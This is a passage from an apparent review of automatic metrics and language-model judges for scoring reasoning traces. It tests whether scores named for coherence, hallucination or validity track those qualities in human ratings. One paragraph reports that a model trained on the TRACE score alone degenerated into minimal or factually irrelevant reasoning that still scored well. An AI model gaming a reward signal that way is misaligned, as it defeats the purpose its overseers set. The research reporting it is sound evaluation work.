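The tests with damaged solutions suggest that Self-Consistency detects contradictions only in some kinds of text. Negating a step clearly lowered the score in EntailmentBank, a set of plain statements about science (0.78). It had little effect in ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles about artificial facts and rules (0.04), or in AQUA's algebra problems (0.10). Replacing an arithmetic operation in AQUA also made no significant difference (0.11).

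Li and colleagues list the same calculation as "coherence_step_vs_step". It agrees modestly with the coherence ratings, with significant correlations of 0.25 to 0.35 on four of the five datasets. On DROP, Self-Consistency agrees with rated coherence less well than Repetition-Step does (0.25 against 0.40), which is a poor result for a score meant to measure coherence.

### Language coherence

The scores for "language coherence", or how naturally a trace flows, do worse. On GSM8K, Perplexity-Chain has a D of −0.34 with rated coherence, so people tended to give lower coherence ratings to the traces that GPT-2 predicted better. The correlation is also negative on SemEval (−0.24) and not significant on the other three datasets. Grammar has a small negative correlation with rated coherence on GSM8K (−0.16), a small positive one on CosmosQA (0.19) and no significant one elsewhere.

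The reward for predictable text probably explains some of this. GPT-2 scores each step with the earlier steps as context, so a copied step is easy to predict. When the researchers repeated a step, Perplexity-Chain rose in all five datasets where they tried it, with D between −0.17 and −0.69. On GSM8K, the score also tends to be higher for traces annotators marked as redundant (−0.68).

Perplexity-Chain is barely sensitive to the order of the steps, although it is computed over the whole trace as one continuous text. Across four datasets, its D for shuffled solutions was between −0.01 and 0.14, even though shuffling the steps should damage the flow of a text more than almost anything else. Perhaps the probability of most words depends on the sentence they are in, so the order of the sentences matters little.

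Nandi and colleagues give the family's initials, LC, a new meaning, "logical consistency", when they discuss their results. But perplexity and grammar scores don't test logic, and on GSM8K the D between Perplexity-Chain and logic errors is −0.35. Someone who relied on the new name and picked the GSM8K traces with the highest Perplexity-Chain scores would tend to pick those with more logic errors.

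### Scores that compare a trace with a reference solution

Golovneva and colleagues also named several scores directly after error types. These scores need a reference solution:

- Hallucination looks for a step that resembles neither the question nor the reference. For each step, it multiplies (1 − alignment with the question) by (1 − alignment with the reference). The score is 1 minus the largest product.
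- Redundancy is the lowest alignment of any step with the reference.
- Missing Step is the lowest alignment of any reference step with the trace.
- Commonsense looks for a reference step that resembles neither the trace nor the question, using the same kind of product as Hallucination.

Suppose the step in a trace that least resembles the question and the reference has an alignment of 0.7 with the question and 0.6 with the reference. Subtracting each alignment from 1 and multiplying the results gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so Hallucination is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. Multiplying is a sensible way to avoid penalizing a step that adds useful general knowledge, because such a step may resemble the reference even if it doesn't resemble the question.

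The scores match their names well when the error is artificial. On EQASC, adding an irrelevant step lowered the Hallucination score almost without exception (a correlation of 0.99) and left Missing Step nearly unchanged (0.03). Removing a step lowered Missing Step every time (1.00) and did not lower Hallucination (−0.30). This suggests very good discriminant validity, but the undamaged solutions in this test were identical to the reference, so any step that differed from the reference was an error. The researchers give this as the reason many of the correlations are perfect. Simple word overlap also separated damaged from undamaged solutions perfectly in many of these tests.

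Real traces differ from the reference in almost every sentence, including the correct ones. The next table shows the D between the scores and human judgments on GSM8K, using the off-the-shelf embedding model that gave these scores their best results. ROUGE-L, added for comparison, measures how many words a trace shares with the reference in the same order. All the correlations are significant except the one between Commonsense and redundancy.

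| Score | Hallucination | Redundancy | Commonsense errors | Missing steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Redundancy | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Commonsense | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Missing Step | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

All four ROSCOE scores correlate most strongly with missing steps, including the three named after other dimensions. The Missing Step score has the weakest correlation with missing steps of the four. ROUGE-L also correlates more strongly with redundancy than the Redundancy score does.

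The Hallucination score correlates more strongly with missing steps than with hallucinations for all three embedding models tested. The same is true on ESNLI, though the correlations are much weaker. Since GSM8K has only 8 traces with a hallucination, the gap between 0.63 and 0.90 could be chance. The similarity of the four rows is more informative, because it suggests that the scores mostly measure how close a trace is to the reference. If a model's reasoning goes wrong, its steps no longer resemble the reference, which lowers the Hallucination and Redundancy scores. The reference's steps also no longer resemble anything in the trace, which lowers the Missing Step and Commonsense scores.

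The Hallucination score, which measures closeness to a correct solution, would still be useful for ranking solutions to problems that already have a reference. On GSM8K, it correlates at 0.81 with the annotators' rating of overall quality, while no ROSCOE score that works without a reference gets above 0.32. But using the Hallucination score to claim that one model hallucinates less than another would be misleading.

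### Info-Chain detects damage but does not identify it

Info-Chain is supposed to measure how well a trace agrees with the question. In the tests with damaged solutions, it responded strongly to 10 of the 12 kinds of damage, more kinds than any other score that works without a reference. The exceptions were removing a step and replacing the names of people or things. The 10 it did respond strongly to include grammar mistakes and shuffled steps, neither of which changes how much of the question's information a trace uses.

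On the MATH dataset of competition problems, Info-Chain had a D of 0.69 for grammar mistakes, 0.75 for shuffled steps, 0.78 for a negated step and 0.76 for a wrong operation. It is therefore good at detecting that a solution contains an error. But a low score barely indicates which of these errors occurred, so "informativeness" is the wrong name for what it detects.

The sensitivity comes from training. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned an embedding model on questions, each paired with an intact solution and a damaged one. The training moved the intact solution's vector toward the question's vector and the damaged solution's vector away from it. Info-Chain is the rescaled cosine between the question's vector and the solution's vector, so the researchers had in effect trained the score to detect their own kinds of damage. For shuffled steps in EntailmentBank, Info-Chain's D was 0.07 with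 an off-the-shelf embedding model and 0.94 with the fine-tuned one. The test solutions were not in the training data, but the damage followed the same rules.

Despite this sensitivity, the fine-tuned score did not correlate significantly with people's ratings of coherence, factuality errors or logic errors in real traces on any of the five datasets.

Even for artificial damage, the scores are hard to compare between datasets. An Info-Chain cut-off of about 0.95 separates EntailmentBank solutions with a repeated step from intact ones fairly well, but it would mark almost every EQASC solution, intact or not, as damaged. Golovneva and colleagues found similar shifts in other scores and in the older comparison metrics. Anyone using Info-Chain to detect damaged solutions would need a new cut-off for each kind of problem.

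### Names that hold up

Some scores track their names much more closely. The table gives the D between each of four scores and the human label closest to its name, again with asterisks for significant results. The embedding-based scores use the fine-tuned model.

| Score and human label | DROP | GSM8K | ESNLI | CosmosQA | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition-Step and redundancy | 0.82* | 0.51* | 0.53* | 0.59* | 0.41* |
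| Source-Consistency and factuality errors | 0.39* | 0.17* | 0.43* | 0.29* | 0.21 |
| Grammar and grammar errors | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.52* |
| Faithfulness-Step and factuality errors | 0.50* | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Repetition-Step has the best evidence that it tracks its name. Its correlation with redundancy is significant on every dataset, and stronger than any of its significant correlations with other human judgments. Redundancy is not exactly repetition, because an unnecessary step need not repeat anything, but the annotators found too few repetitions to test the score against that label. The tests with damaged solutions provide some of the missing evidence. With an off-the-shelf embedding model, the D for repeated steps was between 0.91 and 1.00 on four datasets and 0.63 on ProofWriter.

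Similar wording can still lower the score as much as repetition does. In one correct GSM8K solution, every step gives a number of a gardener's potted plants, first 80, then 98, then 40, then 58. Each step adds something new, but the sentences are worded similarly, and the solution scored as low as those with real repetitions.

Source-Consistency correlates modestly with factuality. The correlation is positive on all five datasets and significant on four. On DROP, GSM8K and ESNLI, the score's highest significant correlation is with factuality, but on CosmosQA it correlates more strongly with redundancy. Scores for individual traces are unreliable. For example, in one ESNLI trace, the model denies that people waiting in a line for beer and curry are "just standing in line", and so rejects the claim that they are standing in line. The annotators marked this as a factuality error, but the trace's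 Source-Consistency score was 0.976.

Faithfulness-Step, which should detect misreadings of the question, correlates significantly with factuality only on DROP. On GSM8K, 56 of the 200 traces contain an error, so a shortage of errors doesn't explain the near-zero result. Checking whether steps contradict the question therefore seems to find misreadings more consistently than measuring their similarity to it, perhaps because a sentence with one wrong number is still very similar to the original.

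The Grammar score correlates positively with grammar errors on every dataset, but each dataset has only 4 to 8 traces with such an error, and only the SemEval result is significant. The damaged solutions provide better evidence. Adding grammar mistakes lowered the score on all five datasets tested, with D between 0.36 and 0.86, while shuffling the steps made almost no difference. Replacing names, which produced odd sentences, also lowered the score, so it responds to unnatural language in general.

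Missing steps are the most common error in the real traces, but no reference-free score is specific to them. Golovneva and colleagues report that none of the reference-free scores consistently detected a removed step across the datasets.

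## Do later metrics match human judgments better?

Researchers have built several metrics to improve on ROSCOE and usually report higher correlations. But most of these correlations are with overall quality, artificial damage to the reasoning, or answer correctness. Few researchers have checked whether a score called "coherence" or "validity" agrees with people's ratings of that dimension.

### RECEVAL

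RECEVAL, a 2023 metric by Prasad and colleagues, judges traces on correctness and informativeness. It first splits each step into short claims by finding the subject, verb and object of each clause. Rules based on sentence structure then pick one claim as the step's conclusion and treat the others as premises. In "Maya had 36 pens and gave 10 away, so she has 26 left", the conclusion is "she has 26 left".

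The name "correctness" covers three scores:

- *Entailment*: the probability, according to an NLI model, that the premises in a step entail its conclusion.
- *Ease*: how much the premises help a language model to generate the conclusion. This version makes allowance for informal steps that leave out a premise.
- *Non-contradiction*: 1 minus the highest probability that the conclusion contradicts the question or an earlier conclusion.

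"Informativeness" is how much a step helps a language model to predict the trace's own answer:

gain = log P(answer, given the steps so far) − log P(answer, given only the earlier steps).

Suppose step 3 of the original pen trace raises the probability of the answer 24 from 0.2 to 0.6. The gain for step 3 is log 3, or about 1.1. If step 4 repeats the number and the probability stays at 0.6, the gain for step 4 is 0. The whole trace gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, both for informativeness and for each version of correctness.

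This rule penalizes some good traces. Among human-written explanations in EntailmentBank, 73% had a positive gain at every step, compared with 35% to 39% of explanations with a repeated, paraphrased or irrelevant step added. The gain is clearly sensitive to uninformative steps, but more than a quarter of the good explanations also contain a step that doesn't help the model.

In tests with other inserted errors, the correctness metric had a Somers' D of 0.89 for hallucinations and 0.88 for negated claims, while the best ROSCOE family reached 0.62 and 0.82. The informativeness metric was a little better than ROSCOE at detecting paraphrased steps (0.68) and irrelevant steps (0.67), but worse at detecting exact repetition (0.66 against 0.83). The main results provide evidence of convergent validity but not of discriminant validity, because they don't include correctness scores for redundant steps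 or informativeness scores for hallucinations.

The results for real traces do allow this comparison. Prasad and colleagues used the human labels from the ROSCOE study for two datasets.

| Human judgment | Correctness, GSM8K | Informativeness, GSM8K | Correctness, DROP | Informativeness, DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic errors | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Factuality errors | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
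| Redundancy | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Rated coherence | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Overall quality | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Of these judgments, redundancy correlates most with informativeness on both datasets, which fits the metric's name. But the 0.83 on DROP is less impressive than it looks, because fewer than 20% of the DROP traces have more than one step. If all the redundant traces have more than one step, a score that only separated one-step traces from longer ones would have a D of at least 0.8.

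Correctness fits its name less well. It correlates more with factuality errors than with logic errors on both datasets, so it may measure groundedness more than step validity. On GSM8K it also correlates more with redundancy than with logic errors.

These comparisons are harder to interpret because Prasad and colleagues calculated the correlation for every version of a score and reported the highest. The 0.37 for factuality and the 0.25 for logic may therefore come from different formulas. The versions can perform very differently. On development data from EntailmentBank, the entailment version had a D of 0.71 for hallucinations, while the non-contradiction version had only 0.14. For negated claims, the non-contradiction version was slightly better (0.90 against 0.84). Someone scoring new traces has to choose a version in advance and can't expect the best figure for every type of error.

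The improvement over ROSCOE on real traces is also small. For logic errors, the highest D rises from 0.22 to 0.25 on GSM8K and from 0.10 to 0.16 on DROP. For rated coherence, it rises from 0.26 to 0.31 on GSM8K and stays at 0.36 on DROP. Each dataset has so few logic errors that D can shift by about 0.09 to 0.15 by chance, so these results don't establish that RECEVAL detects bad logic better. RECEVAL probably wouldn't reliably catch the pen trace's wrong subtraction either, because its correctness score has a D of only 0.24 with arithmetic errors. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a calculator could handle these errors better.

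### The parts of MarODE

MarODE, the metric that Nandi and colleagues published in 2026, is the average of three scores called coherence, quality and evidence alignment.

*Coherence* comes from a random walk. Imagine a board with one square for each step of the trace. A counter starts somewhere in the first third and repeatedly jumps to another square, with a preference for steps whose embeddings are similar to the current one. The probability of jumping from step *i* to step *j* is

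P(*i* → *j*) = exp(cos(*i*, *j*)/τ) / (the sum of exp(cos(*i*, *k*)/τ) over every other step *k*),

where a smaller τ makes similarity matter more. The coherence score is the share of jumps that land on a neighboring square, averaged over 256 walks.

The idea is that each step in a good trace should be most similar to the steps next to it. A jump backward counts as much as a jump forward. Reversing the whole argument would leave each step with the same neighbors, so it would change the score only by changing where the walks start.

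The score also depends heavily on length. If all the steps are about equally similar, a trace of *N* steps scores about 2/*N*, which is 0.5 for the four-step pen trace and 0.1 for a trace of 20 steps. A two-step trace always scores 1, because the counter can move to only one place.

*Quality* is the average of two scores, "redundancy" and "directional consistency". To calculate redundancy, MarODE compares pairs of steps and gives each pair a penalty of exp(−*d*/4), where *d* is the number of words that appear in only one of the two steps. The score is 1 minus the average penalty, so a high redundancy score means the trace has little redundancy. For "There are now 80 plants" and "There are now 98 plants", *d* is 2 and the penalty is 0.61, even if the second sentence is an essential new result.

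Directional consistency starts with a belief *p* of 0.5 and updates it at each step:

d*p*/d*t* = ρ(*S* − 0.5)*p*(1 − *p*), with *S* = (*e* − *c* + 1)/2.

Here *e* and *c* are the probabilities of entailment and contradiction between a step and the one before it, and ρ sets how fast *p* changes. In the equation's exact solution, the log-odds of *p*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), change at each step by an amount proportional to *e* − *c*. Solving the differential equation is therefore equivalent to summing *e* − *c* over the steps and converting the total to a number between 0 and 1.

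The two halves of quality can conflict. An exact copy of a step raises directional consistency, because it entails the original, but lowers the redundancy score. The derivation in the paper's appendix also uses the probability that each step entails the *previous* one, although in an argument the earlier steps should support the later ones.

*Evidence alignment* matches each step with the most similar sentence in the supplied evidence. If the two are similar enough, the step's score starts at 0.5, rises for entailment and falls for contradiction. MarODE averages these scores over all steps. Of the three parts, this one has the clearest connection to its name.

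### MarODE and older metrics against human ratings

Nandi and colleagues had three experts evaluate 600 traces, 150 from each of four datasets. Their questionnaire asked about logical progression, clarity, grounding in the evidence, whether the verdict follows from the steps, and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 5. (The published version asks the clarity question twice in the same words. One of the two was probably meant to be about redundancy.)

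The researchers then compared the metrics with a single human score, which they call a holistic judgment of quality. They don't say whether this score is the answer to the overall question or a combination of several answers, or how well the experts agreed. The table gives each metric's Somers' D with this score.

| Metric | EntailmentBank | ProofWriter | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
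| ROSCOE, averaged | −0.01 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| RECEVAL | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| MarODE | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| MarODE's coherence alone | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MarODE's quality alone | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| MarODE's evidence alignment alone | 0.17 | 0.14 | not reported | 0.07 |

MarODE agrees with the experts better than the older metrics do on three datasets. RECEVAL is slightly ahead on StrategyQA, with 0.26 to MarODE's 0.23, but 150 traces are too few to show that the difference is real. Even MarODE's best result, a D of 0.34, is modest. It means that, ignoring ties, MarODE puts two differently rated traces in the right order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

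The near-zero results for ROSCOE and RECEVAL may be partly due to the choice of traces, which Nandi and colleagues selected as high-quality reference data. If most of the traces are good, there is little variation in quality for any metric to detect. Nandi and colleagues also ran ROSCOE with a general embedding model instead of the one its developers had trained.

MarODE's success on each dataset seems to come from a different component. On EntailmentBank, evidence alignment alone does as well as the whole metric. Coherence alone nearly matches the whole metric on GSM8K, as does quality alone on StrategyQA. If the experts' overall impressions depend on different things in different datasets, an average of three scores could correlate with those impressions on every dataset even if none of the three measures the dimension it is named after.

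Nandi and colleagues could have used the questionnaire to test more directly whether the coherence and evidence alignment scores measure what they are named after. If the names are accurate, the coherence score should agree more with answers about logical progression than with answers about grounding, and the evidence alignment score should agree more with answers about grounding. They don't report these comparisons.

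They conclude that coherence is the primary driver of reasoning quality, mainly from a test on artificially damaged traces. They applied up to six of 14 kinds of damage to each trace and lowered its target score by 0.1 for each one, so random hyphens count as much as an unsupported conclusion. The coherence part had a D of 0.17 to 0.29 with this target, and the quality part had at most 0.06. This is evidence that the random-walk score reacts to damage in general, but it doesn't show that the score reacts to lost coherence in particular, or that coherence matters most to a human reader.

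The same test gives a clearer result for ROSCOE, whose scores had an average D of only 0.06 to 0.10. Many of those scores had almost perfectly detected the artificial errors that ROSCOE's own developers inserted, so a metric that detects one set of inserted errors evidently may not detect another.

### Reweighting ROSCOE

Researchers can also combine existing scores instead of designing new ones. *ReScorer* (Mohta, de Silva and colleagues, 2024) used logistic regression to combine 14 ROSCOE scores into one number that predicts human ratings. The scored texts were a language model's reasons for deciding whether products fell under a policy at Amazon.

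People rated 2,906 of these reasons as high quality, 4 as medium and 52 as low. The researchers added thousands of artificial bad examples by pairing products with reasons written for other products. Their combined score had a D of 0.62 on the resulting test set, compared with 0.03 for the best single ROSCOE score. But on the human-rated reasons alone, the combined score had a D of −0.11, compared with 0.21 for a plain average of the ROSCOE scores.

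The test set contained only about ten reasons that people had rated low, so none of the results on human ratings are reliable. Random scores had a D of −0.31, which shows how far chance can move the figure. A version of ReScorer trained only on human ratings reached 0.22, about the same as the plain average. The large gain is therefore in detecting mismatched reasons, a narrower task than judging quality as people do.

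### TRACE and correct answers

Some researchers validate a metric without human ratings of the quality it is named after. *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, for example, compares its own two measures with ROSCOE's Faithfulness-Step. Faithfulness-Step averages 0.781 for each of three models (a base model, a fine-tuned version and a version trained with reinforcement learning), but the paper's measures differ between them. ROSCOE may be failing to detect a real difference in the reasoning, or the new measures may be responding to something else. Comparing the metrics with each other can't show which explanation is right.

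Researchers more often validate metrics against correct answers. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) does this for a metric with two parts, "State Validity" and "Transition Coherence". The metric draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory of argument, in which a *warrant* is the reasoning that connects evidence to the claim it supports. A classifier labels each sentence with one or more of eight elements, including claim, evidence, warrant, qualifier (stating how certain the writer is) and monitoring (checking progress).

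State Validity is how closely each sentence's labels match a list of allowed combinations. A plain claim scores 1. A claim with a qualifier scores 0.5, because only one of its two labels matches. Transition Coherence depends on how one sentence follows another:

Transition Coherence = ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions)/all transitions + 1).

A warrant followed by a claim counts as a good transition, while a qualifier followed by another qualifier counts as a bad one. The final score is 0.7 × State Validity + 0.3 × Transition Coherence.

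Neither part checks whether a sentence is true or follows from the previous ones. If the classifier labels "Taking 10 pens from 36 pens leaves 24 pens" as a claim, this false sentence gets full marks for State Validity. "I think 26 pens are left" would probably get half marks, although it is correct. The score measures something closer to plain, unhesitating argument than to the logical validity of steps.

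Kim and Yang report a correlation of 0.74 between TRACE and accuracy across 273 combinations of seven models and 39 benchmarks. Within each model, the correlation across benchmarks is between 0.78 and 0.91. But difficulty could produce these results, because models get hard questions wrong more often and may also hesitate more when answering them. Kim and Yang find that correct answers have higher TRACE scores in each of six subject areas, by 0.04 to 0.07 on average. Difficulty could explain this too, because these areas mix easy and hard questions. "Math & Logic", for instance, includes both grade-school problems and the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

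Comparing different models on the same questions removes much of this problem. Kim and Yang's published averages give a correlation of about 0.92 across the seven models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only about 0.32 on the AIME. On the AIME, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 have almost identical TRACE scores (0.582 and 0.581), although Claude got 32% of the questions right and DeepSeek 92%. With only seven models, both correlations are very uncertain. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also warns that differences in writing style between models can bias a metric in such comparisons.

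How Kim and Yang chose the good and bad transitions is a bigger problem for the name "Transition Coherence". They tried many sets and kept the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy, provided it also fitted the theories. The correlation with accuracy is therefore partly a product of the selection, so it isn't independent evidence that the chosen transitions are coherent.

Kim and Yang compared the classifier's labels with those of three researchers on 400 sentences. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was highest for qualifiers (0.82) and lowest for warrants (0.55), the element closest to logic. This comparison tests only the labels, since people didn't rate the validity or coherence of whole traces.

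Kim and Yang also used TRACE as a reward in training, which gives more direct evidence of what the score measures. When it was the only reward, the model's reasoning shrank to one claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. With an added reward for length, the model wrote well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant. Only a third reward, for correct answers, prevented this. With all three rewards, the model got 84.7% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 77.9% without TRACE. TRACE can evidently be useful in training, but an unsound trace can still score well on it. Kim and Yang acknowledge that a high-scoring trace may contain faults such as wrong premises and calculation errors.

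Accuracy is a reasonable standard for utility, which people define by whether a step helps reach the correct answer. Lee and Hockenmaier describe the usual test, in which a researcher uses a metric to pick the best of several solutions and checks how often that solution is right. When Prasad and colleagues ran this kind of test on GSM8K, choosing among 20 solutions with RECEVAL raised a model's accuracy from 17.3% to 20.5%.

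For other dimensions, a good metric need not correlate with accuracy. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measure whether a model relies on the connections between steps that its trace expresses, and how much it relies on steps that don't lead to the answer. When they deliberately introduced hidden dependence or off-path reasoning, the scores changed as intended. But both scores were weakly or inconsistently associated with correct answers, so someone who validated them only against accuracy would probably have rejected them.

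### Tests of one dimension at a time

Jacovi and colleagues tested automatic verifiers separately on groundedness and step validity. The verifiers did worse on step validity, although the language models that wrote the traces did worse on groundedness. Similarly, RECEVAL's correctness score agrees better with factuality labels than with logic labels. This is probably because checking groundedness means comparing a step with a supplied text, which is close to what NLI models learn to do. Checking an inference can require a calculation or several earlier steps at once.

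Most of the recent studies that report agreement with humans separately for each dimension use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to give the ratings. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025), a judge's ratings of 120 responses agreed with expert annotations at a kappa of 0.87 for factual correctness, 0.83 for logical consistency and 0.62 for reasoning structure. A single average would not have shown that agreement was much weaker on structure.

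Other studies score several dimensions and then combine the results. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has a judge rate faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality, but reports the judge's agreement with people on 500 samples as a single correlation, 0.73. *Beyond Output Correctness* averages RECEVAL's scores into one number before comparing them with correctness labels. These results can support a claim about overall quality or correctness, but they can't show whether each score measures the dimension it is named after.

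An automatic coherence score can agree better with human ratings of overall quality than with human ratings of coherence. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a judge's "coherence" score correlated at 0.67 with a composite of all the human ratings but at only 0.36 with the human coherence ratings. Its "correctness" score correlated with those coherence ratings at 0.90. The reported p-values imply only about five data points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The texts were also interpretive answers rather than reasoning traces.

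## Do language-model judges keep the dimensions apart?

Unlike an average of cosine similarities, an LLM judge can take into account a definition of what it is rating. A researcher can define coherence in the prompt and ask the judge to score a reasoning trace for it, but this doesn't guarantee that the score measures coherence. A judge can receive separate instructions for coherence, step validity and relevance and still return nearly the same score for all three.

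### How a judge scores a dimension

A typical prompt has four parts, according to Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. For the pen trace, they might be:

1. A description of the task: "You will read a solution to a mathematics problem."
2. The criterion: "Coherence (1–5). Do the question and the earlier steps supply everything each step needs?"
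3. The question and the trace.
4. A request for the rating: "Coherence (score only):"

G-Eval, an influential method from 2023, ends its prompts with a request like the fourth part. A model's answer can vary from run to run, so Chiang and Lee averaged 20 ratings of each text. A trace with 15 ratings of 4 and five of 3 would score 3.75.

To get a "step validity" score, the researcher rewrites the criterion in the prompt and changes the name in the last line, but keeps the same model, trace and scale. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two scores share almost their whole method, so anything else that affects the judge, such as a wrong answer or a polished style, can change both.

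The wording of the prompt's last line also affects the ratings. Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT rate the coherence of the SummEval news summaries, changing that line but keeping the definition of coherence the same. When the line asked for the "score only", ChatGPT's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.34. The correlation rose to 0.46 when they allowed a free-text answer, although ChatGPT still mostly replied with a bare number. It rose to 0.64 when they asked ChatGPT to analyze the summary before rating it.

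A judge's written analysis can also make its rating look better founded than it is. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that research on judges' explanations mostly assesses *face validity*, which is whether a measure looks right on the surface. It also warns that judges often conflate dimensions such as fluency and relevance.

### Older evidence from summarization

Xiao and colleagues used a multitrait-multimethod table to compare G-Eval's scores with expert ratings of the SummEval summaries. The table below gives Kendall's tau between GPT-4's scores and the experts' ratings, across 17 summarization systems.

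| GPT-4 score | Expert coherence | Expert consistency | Expert fluency | Expert relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Consistency | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Fluency | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The coherence score agrees better with the experts' ratings of fluency and relevance than with their ratings of coherence, so it fails Campbell and Fiske's second condition. The fluency score also fails, the consistency score passes, and the relevance score narrowly passes. GPT-4's scores for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.69 for the experts' ratings of the same two dimensions.

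The same analysis included GPT-3.5, a weaker judge, and none of its four scores meets the second condition. GPT-4 agreed more closely with the experts on the same dimension (an average of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for GPT-3.5), but it did not separate the dimensions much better. The average correlation between different dimensions was 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.73 for GPT-3.5, both well above the experts' 0.52. With only 17 systems, a gap like the one between 0.65 and 0.75 could easily be chance, so the general pattern is better evidence than any single pair of numbers.

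High correlations between dimensions could also mean that good summaries tend to be good in every way. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, avoided this problem with a perturbation test. They damaged each of 1,000 short texts in 18 ways, each aimed at one quality. GPT-3.5 then rated the original and damaged versions on 11 criteria, from 1 to 5. The researchers had 40 people judge which criteria each kind of damage should affect. When they used detailed definitions, their judgments matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

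The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell for some of the changes.

| Change to the text | Coherence | Fluency | Grammaticality | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap sentences | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Add unsuitable connectives ("therefore", "however") | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Delete a sentence | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
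| Misspell words | 1.16 | 3.27 | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Change facts so that they conflict with the source | 2.91 | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.68 | 2.52 |

Swapping sentences and adding unsuitable connectives should damage coherence, but these changes barely lowered the coherence score. Changing facts lowered it by 2.91 points, about 19 times as much as swapping sentences did. One altered summary of a chat about tablets wrongly names Apple as the best brand. It is still grammatical and easy to follow, and readers can find the mistake only by comparing it with the chat. Yet changes like this one lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points on average.

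GPT-4 did better when scores should have fallen and worse when they should have stayed the same. It was especially sensitive to bad grammar and contradictions, whatever the criterion. Prometheus, a smaller model trained to evaluate text, did worst in both cases. Scores still converged when Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, so they suspect that the models have a default way of evaluating text that a definition only partly changes.

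These models are now several generations old, and results on summaries may not hold for reasoning traces. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a newer study of summaries, finds that the gap between judges and people varies by dimension and is smaller for fluency and relevance. So a judge may be a good substitute for people on one dimension but a poor one on another.

### Judges of reasoning traces

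The most direct recent evidence on reasoning comes from *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how much models' performance depends on prompt wording. A judge rated traces for multiple-choice questions on several dimensions, each from 0 to 100. Every pair of dimensions correlated at 0.9 or higher. The researchers therefore used only the judge's rating of overall quality, which correlated with each of the other dimensions at 0.94 or higher.

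Dropping the separate scores was sensible, but the correlations alone don't prove that the judge confused the dimensions. Only human ratings of the same traces on the same dimensions could show how much of the overlap is real.

Most other studies compare a judge's marks with people's marks only on the same dimension. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026), Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff had human markers and three LLM judges grade five models' solutions to 50 statistics questions. All the graders used the same rubric, with separate marks from 0 to 5 for correctness, step-by-step explanation, and interpretation and reasoning. The judges had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they also received a correct solution. The table gives Kendall's tau between each judge's marks and the average human marks for the same dimension.

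| Judge | Correctness | Explanation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, fine-tuned on statistics | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned on statistics | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

All three judges did better than the older text metrics in the study, none of which exceeded 0.11. But the results don't show whether a judge's reasoning mark measures reasoning. A judge that based all three marks on one overall impression of each solution could produce rows as even as those for LLaMA and Mistral, provided the human marks also tended to rise and fall together. Nagarkar and colleagues don't report how the judges' correctness marks correlate with the human reasoning marks, which would help to show whether the judges separate the two.

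The two judge outputs printed in the appendix are consistent with the suspicion that the judge scores every dimension from a single impression. DeepSeek gave a correct solution 4.5 on all three dimensions. It gave the other solution 3.5 on all three and called it "mostly correct", although it used the wrong method and put a gambler's chance of winning at about 0.05 instead of 0.25. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a judge can give the same mark on every dimension even when it misses a solution's mistakes.

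*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests how well AI agents plan experiments. One of its authors rated 30 traces, and the Spearman correlation between those ratings and the language-model judge's scores was 0.43 for designing experiments that can tell hypotheses apart and 0.68 for predicting results. The researchers selected these two dimensions from four partly because the judge's scores for them correlated strongly with task accuracy, so the design scores could reflect either the quality of the experimental design or the agent's success at the task.

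Agreement can be much lower in other fields. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three LLM judges and three people assess reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each judge's scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes that the judges follow a pattern common to models instead of human judgment. That may be true, but the human ratings were also bunched near the top of the scale, which would lower any judge's correlation with them.

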